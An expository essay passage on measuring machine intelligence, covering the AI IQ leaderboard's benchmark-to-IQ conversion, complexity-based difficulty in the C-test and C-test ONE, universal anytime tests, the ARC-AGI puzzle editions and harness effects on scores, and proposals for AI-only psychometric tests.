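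4. The IQ is the plain average of the four areas. A model needs results in at least two of them, and the site fills gaps with deliberately low estimates.

In mid-May 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest score, about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, had about 75.

The ceilings are a sensible precaution because they prevent a company from raising its model's score much by training it on the answers to an old benchmark. The rule for missing results also removes an incentive to publish only a model's best scores. But the rule gives a model that few people have tested a lower IQ than an equally good model with complete results.

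The conversion curves are the weakest part. Critics complain that the site doesn't fully disclose how Shea made or checked them, and VentureBeat notes that the site shows the curves' shapes but not their exact formulas. Because each area counts for a quarter of the total, a 16-point change in one area moves the total by 4 points, which is the whole gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders can't tell whether another equally reasonable curve would reverse their order.

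Publishing the formulas would not be enough to justify calling the result an IQ. A person with an IQ of 136 has outscored about 99 percent of a norm group, but no norm group has taken these 12 benchmarks. Testing one wouldn't help much with the hardest benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, which contains problems that are difficult even for professional mathematicians. Nearly everyone with an IQ of 85, 100 or 115 would score zero, so the curve that converts raw scores to IQs has to be a guess over most of the human range.

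The low end of the scale also looks odd. About 95 percent of people have an IQ above 75, but most of them could not match GPT-4 Turbo at writing code or answering questions about law and medicine.

Other critics object to any single score because models' abilities are too uneven. One commentator pointed out that GPT-5.5 had reached the limit of a demanding knowledge test but still failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. The factor analyses partly counter this objection, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But they don't account for failures like the one on ClockBench, because the correlations come mostly from benchmarks that developers chose for seeming hard or useful, and these seldom include easy everyday tasks.

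There is no evidence for the site's bell curve, on which readers can look up how a model ranks among people. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that the site describes IQ as a metaphor and not as a clearly measurable quantity. Users also said that the charts were much easier to follow than another large table of results. These points are a fair defence of the site as a summary of benchmarks, but it could use the metaphor without the bell curve.

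The Epoch index also uses at least half of AI IQ's benchmarks, including both sets of ARC puzzles and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. If the two rank models in a similar order, this is weak confirmation, because much of their data is the same. The main difference is that Epoch AI uses the models' results to estimate how hard each benchmark is, while Shea sets the curves by hand.

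AI IQ mostly adds practical information. It shows scores for the four areas and plots each model's IQ against the cost of a standard amount of work. GPT-5.5 cost over $30 and Claude Opus 4.7 over $50, while several models scoring between 112 and 120 cost $1 to $5. A company with thousands of routine documents to sort can use the chart to pick a few cheap models and try them on a sample. It would learn just as much if the scores were labelled as benchmark averages.

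## What would a test for both people and machines need?

Psychologists call an item hard if few people in the norm group solve it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that this definition can't work for machines, which have no norm group. Anyone can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones, so a failure rate among machines would depend on which programs the researcher included. They propose to calculate an item's difficulty from theory instead.

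### Difficulty as the length of a search

The theory starts from the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A one-line program can print a million alternating ones and zeros. A million coin tosses usually have no program much shorter than a list of the results. The length of the shortest program, in bits, is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can calculate it, so test designers use a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which also takes running time into account:

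Kt = the smallest value of l + log₂ s

Here l is the length in bits of a program that prints the string, and s is the number of steps the program takes.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains why Kt measures difficulty. Suppose a solver knows nothing and tries all possible programs, giving less time to longer ones. If the right program has l bits and runs for s steps, the solver will find it after at most 2^l × s steps. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, the limit is 2^20 × 2^10 = 2^30 steps, or about a billion. Kt is the exponent, 30, so each increase of 1 in Kt doubles the limit.

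### Letter series from short programs

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used this theory to build the C-test, which consists of letter series much like those in IQ tests. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) includes three of these series. The difficulty of a series, k, is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it.

| k | Series | Next letter |
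|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The second series alternates between two simpler ones. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters are a, z, y and x, which go backwards through the alphabet, wrapping around from a to z. The letters in between are a, c and e, which go forwards in steps of two, so the next letter is g. A program for this series has to keep track of two letters, change each by a different amount and print them in turn, whereas a program for a, d, g, j needs only one letter and one kind of step.

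People have long objected to series items because any continuation fits some rule. The C-test addresses this by using only series whose simplest rule is clearly simpler than any rule that gives a different answer. It would exclude a, b, b, c, c, for example, because two rules of about equal length give different answers. If the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If a appears once and each later letter twice, the next letter is d.

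The designers chose series with k from 7 to 14 because those below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 challenged even them. When they gave the test to people, success fell as k rose (Hernández-Orallo 2015, *C-tests revisited*), and people's scores correlated strongly with their IQ test results. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the experiment as amateur and concede that scores on many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. The fall in success is more interesting evidence than the correlation, because nobody had used people's answers to set k.

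The method has two practical weaknesses. First, a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity by at most the length of a translator between them, which hardly matters for a string of a million symbols but could matter a great deal for a series of eight letters. Second, finding the shortest program is slow. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the C-test's designers had to run over 2 trillion programs to establish the complexity of one with 15 symbols.

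### A simple program beats people

The designers had planned to give the C-test to machines as well, before the Perl program that averaged 96 on IQ tests appeared. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the program solved some C-test series with high k and could score slightly better than people overall. They considered this fatal to the research plan.

The Perl program showed that the C-test doesn't measure intelligence in every test-taker, by the same argument as for Eysenck's tests, but it didn't refute the theory of difficulty. The value of k describes a search by a solver that starts with no knowledge, whereas the Perl program started with rules for the common types of series and so had much less to search through. Difficulty therefore depends on what the solver already knows. A test for both people and machines has to take that knowledge into account or use items that nobody has prepared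 for.

The C-test also covers only one ability. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions the criticism that such tests are static. The test-taker finds a pattern but never chooses an action that affects what happens next, so the test requires no planning. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that the C-test measures at most part of intelligence.

### A test for any test-taker

They next proposed a universal test, which an examiner could give to a person, an animal or a machine, whatever its ability or speed. It is also an "anytime" test, meaning the examiner can stop at any time and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

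The test relies on rewards, as tests for animals do. In one example, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and can press one of three buttons. If it presses the button that matches the ball's cell, it gets a banana. The examiner could give the same task to a person with coins as the reward, and to a program with numbers as the reward.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) separates the task, which must stay the same for everyone, from the interface, which has to suit the test-taker. A fair interface doesn't give away part of the solution or hide information about the task. The verbal descriptions of the Mensa puzzles may well not meet this condition.

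A bad interface can hide an ability completely. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of Scott Routley, a Canadian patient whom doctors assumed to be in a vegetative state. He would have scored zero on an ordinary test, but brain scans later showed that he could hear questions and answer yes or no by imagining things.

An examiner who doesn't know which interface suits a test-taker has to try several and take the best result. This makes a universal test longer and can make it less precise. Suppose an examiner tries 60 combinations of interface, speed and reward, with ten yes-or-no questions each. A test-taker who guesses has only about a 1 percent chance of getting nine or more right on any one combination, but a 48 percent chance of doing so at least once in 60 tries. To rule out luck, the examiner would have to repeat the best combination with new questions.

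Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that, in general, measurement becomes harder and less efficient the less the examiner knows about the test-taker. They recommend universal tests only for test-takers the examiner knows nothing about. Ordinary IQ tests work better for people, and an examiner can use a special test for a known machine or read its code.

The 2010 test starts with very simple tasks and adjusts their complexity and speed to how well the test-taker is doing. This saves some time because nobody spends long on tasks that are far too easy. It works only if the examiner knows in advance how hard each task is, and the theory is supposed to provide that information.

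In interactive tasks, however, complexity doesn't always match difficulty. A game with thousands of lines of code may be easy to win by pressing the same button every time. In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo explains that letter series didn't have this problem because the program that generates a series is also its solution. For games, he proposes measuring difficulty by the shortest strategy that does well enough.

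He contrasts this with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which averages performance over all possible environments and weights each environment of complexity K by 2^−K. An environment of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. Critics object that a few very simple environments largely determine the result.

An early prototype of the universal test gave people and some standard learning algorithms the same tasks through different interfaces, and people didn't clearly outperform the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo infer that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. They point out that its patterns were simple, it didn't adapt, and it involved no social behaviour.

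Rejecting the test because people failed to beat the algorithms is reasonable here, although it resembles what the committee does when it replaces its test battery each time a machine passes. Independent evidence shows that those algorithms could do little else. The inference would be much weaker for a system whose abilities are in dispute.

### Puzzles from shared basic knowledge

The best-known current tests for both people and machines are the ARC-AGI series. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first edition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and compared its format to Raven's matrices. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. The test-taker draws the answer instead of choosing from options that could give it away.

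Chollet listed the knowledge that the tasks assume. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), it includes simple counting, basic geometry such as symmetry, and the ideas that objects persist and that agents pursue goals. Developmental psychologists think people are born with much of this knowledge. The list improves on IQ tests, which leave their assumptions unstated, because critics can check each task against it.

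Comparing human and machine intelligence "on equal footing" requires more than shared knowledge, so *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the design allows it. People see coloured pictures, while language models usually receive grids of numbers. A model may also have practised on thousands of similar tasks, whereas most people are new to the format.

The three editions have different human baselines. *Fast and flexible* (2021) gives the figure for the first, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites the figure for the second, and ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the rest of the table.

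| Edition | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 83.8% on average, on a selection of tasks | About 20% in 2020, 53.5% in 2024 (contest winners or best entries) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 66% on a random task | 24% in 2025 (contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Every game solvable | Below 1% in March 2026 |

ARC Prize tested the second edition on over 400 untrained people to make sure that every task was solvable. A task counts as solvable even if many people fail it, and a person who attempts a random task has only a 66 percent chance of success. A system that solved 80 percent of the tasks would therefore do better than the average person but still fall short of solving every task that people can solve. Neither comparison provides a norm that could turn a score into a rank.

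The contest results understate what AI systems could do, because contestants work under strict limits on computing power. By October 2026, Hernández-Orallo noted that several editions had become saturated, meaning the best systems scored too close to the top for the test to separate them. Scores rose even faster on the third edition. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for those two models, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent under the standard conditions.

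The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes part of the progress on the first two editions to practice. A company can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the correct ones, millions of times. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC tasks use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

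The transcript is good evidence that the model had already learned the format, but not that it had memorised answers, since ARC Prize keeps the official test tasks private. Learning the format beforehand is still enough to undermine the comparison with untrained people, just as the Perl program's built-in rules did.

For the third edition, ARC Prize therefore built games meant to differ from each other and from existing video games. It checks this using the same idea as the C-test. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50 percent shorter than their separate solutions combined. For example, if each game alone takes a program of 100 lines, a joint program of 100 lines or fewer would be a reason to drop one of the games. ARC Prize also had programs press buttons at random for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could win by luck after the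 first level.

ARC Prize says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and expects to need new editions as systems improve. Each edition helps show what systems still can't do, but the tests have to keep changing, as CAPTCHAs do. The series excludes tasks that people can't solve, even if machines could solve them. The editions also have no common scale, so a lower score on a new edition doesn't mean that AI systems have become less able.

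### One model, two sets of conditions

A harness is the software that passes each picture of the game to the model and carries out the model's move. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's notes, and 99.9 percent on the same day with the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and also condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

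The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had benefited similarly. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness.

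Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had published this comparison, later pointed out that the lower figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, a smaller but still large gain over Sol.

The standard harness suits comparisons between AI systems, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a system with people. A person playing a game remembers what she was thinking one move ago. The standard harness is more like a relay in which a new player takes over at every move with only the previous players' notes. ARC Prize would have to test people in such a relay to get a fair human baseline for that harness.

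Even with the adapter, the conditions aren't equal. The score compares the number of actions a test-taker needs with the number people need. This penalises systems that try everything, but it leaves out the reasoning and tool calls between moves. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and that it wrote down the games' rules in a compact notation of its own. Whether it learned the games more efficiently than people depends on whether efficiency includes the thinking between moves, which probably matters to a company paying thousands of dollars for a run.

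### A scale that predicts success

Hernández-Orallo's 2026 paper revises the C-test to correct its assumption that the solver knows nothing. Items in the new version, C-test ONE, can draw on general knowledge. For example, the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro is ordered by the rule of following the Mediterranean coast.

To measure difficulty, he looks for the smallest hint that enables a small language model, Qwen3-14B, to continue the series. The hint's size is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the hint's words after reading the series. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is therefore 10 bits. The running time adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes. If it processes 256 tokens, that adds 8 bits to the 10-bit hint, for a difficulty of 18. For 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 the model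 needs no hint, so only the running time counts.

Another model first generates the rule and derives the series from it, so the small model only has to confirm that a hint leads to the right continuation, not solve the item by itself. This makes it possible to produce items with known answers that are too hard for any existing system.

Of 151 items, 51 passed all the checks. Twelve language models then tried to give the next five terms of each series. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' success was −0.79. Hernández-Orallo fitted a curve for each model to estimate its chance of success at each level of difficulty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated chance falls from about 79 percent at 100 bits to 67 percent at 129, 33 percent at 190 and 11 percent at 250.

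These predictions are promising but need a stricter test. Hernández-Orallo fitted the curves to the same 51 items, so they are still untested on new items. A much simpler measure, based only on how improbable the visible part of the series is, reached −0.68. The items are all sequences, so the curve doesn't indicate how well GPT-5.6 Sol would plan a journey or repair a program.

An item's difficulty in bits also depends on which small model is used to measure it. GPT-5.6 Sol solves half of the items at a difficulty of about 160 bits when measured with Qwen3-14B, about 150 with Phi-4, and about 240 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The last figure is an extrapolation, because it lies beyond the hardest item that Qwen3-8B could check. Results are therefore comparable only if everyone measures difficulty with the same model, much as IQ scores are comparable only with the same norms.

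A single difficulty rating also doesn't show why an item is hard. Hernández-Orallo therefore varied the number of facts to recall separately from the number of steps to carry out on them. For "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months", one has to recall two lists, reverse one and interleave them. The models tended to fail on items with many steps and few facts. Someone planning to use a model for a task could rate the task on the same two demands, but the pattern may not hold for tasks that don't involve sequences.

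The twelve test-takers were all language models, but people could take the test too. Plotting their success against the same bits would let researchers compare people and models without IQ norms. Researchers would have to account for differences in knowledge, because the items are in English and lean towards Western culture, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges. A person who has never learned the chemical elements can't continue H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, however good she is at finding patterns.

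### Tests for AI systems only

Sühr and colleagues, who argue that human tests lack invariance for AI, would give up the comparison with people and build new tests for AI systems. They would use psychologists' method of developing tests, but not the items it has produced for people. Researchers would first decide what behaviour they want to explain and which traits might underlie it. They would then write items, try them out on a sample of AI systems and check that the scores predict how other systems behave. Some of the traits might resemble human ones, while others might be entirely new.

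Consistency across different wordings of a question would be a natural thing to measure. Some language models change their answer when the order of the options is reversed. People rarely do, so tests for humans don't need to check for this. A researcher could write each question in several versions, count how often each model changes its answer, and then check whether the models that change most also contradict themselves most in long conversations with customers.

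Sühr and colleagues insist on experiments that could prove the researcher wrong. They cite a method for showing which parts of an image a recognition system uses. Its pictures seemed convincing until someone tried it on systems with random settings and got similar pictures. The equivalent check for a new test would include a system that plainly lacks the trait. For instance, if a program that always picks the first option appears steady, the test needs another condition.

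An AI-only test avoids the question of whether a trait means the same in people and machines, but it still needs a sample of AI systems, and the same problems arise because the systems are often closely related and change quickly. The C-test's approach sets an item's difficulty without a sample, but needs one to find out whether that difficulty predicts anything. A company choosing between two models doesn't need a human scale, but a hospital deciding whether a model can take over a clerk's work does need to compare it with people. It can do this by having the model and a clerk code the same hundred patient files and counting the errors each makes.
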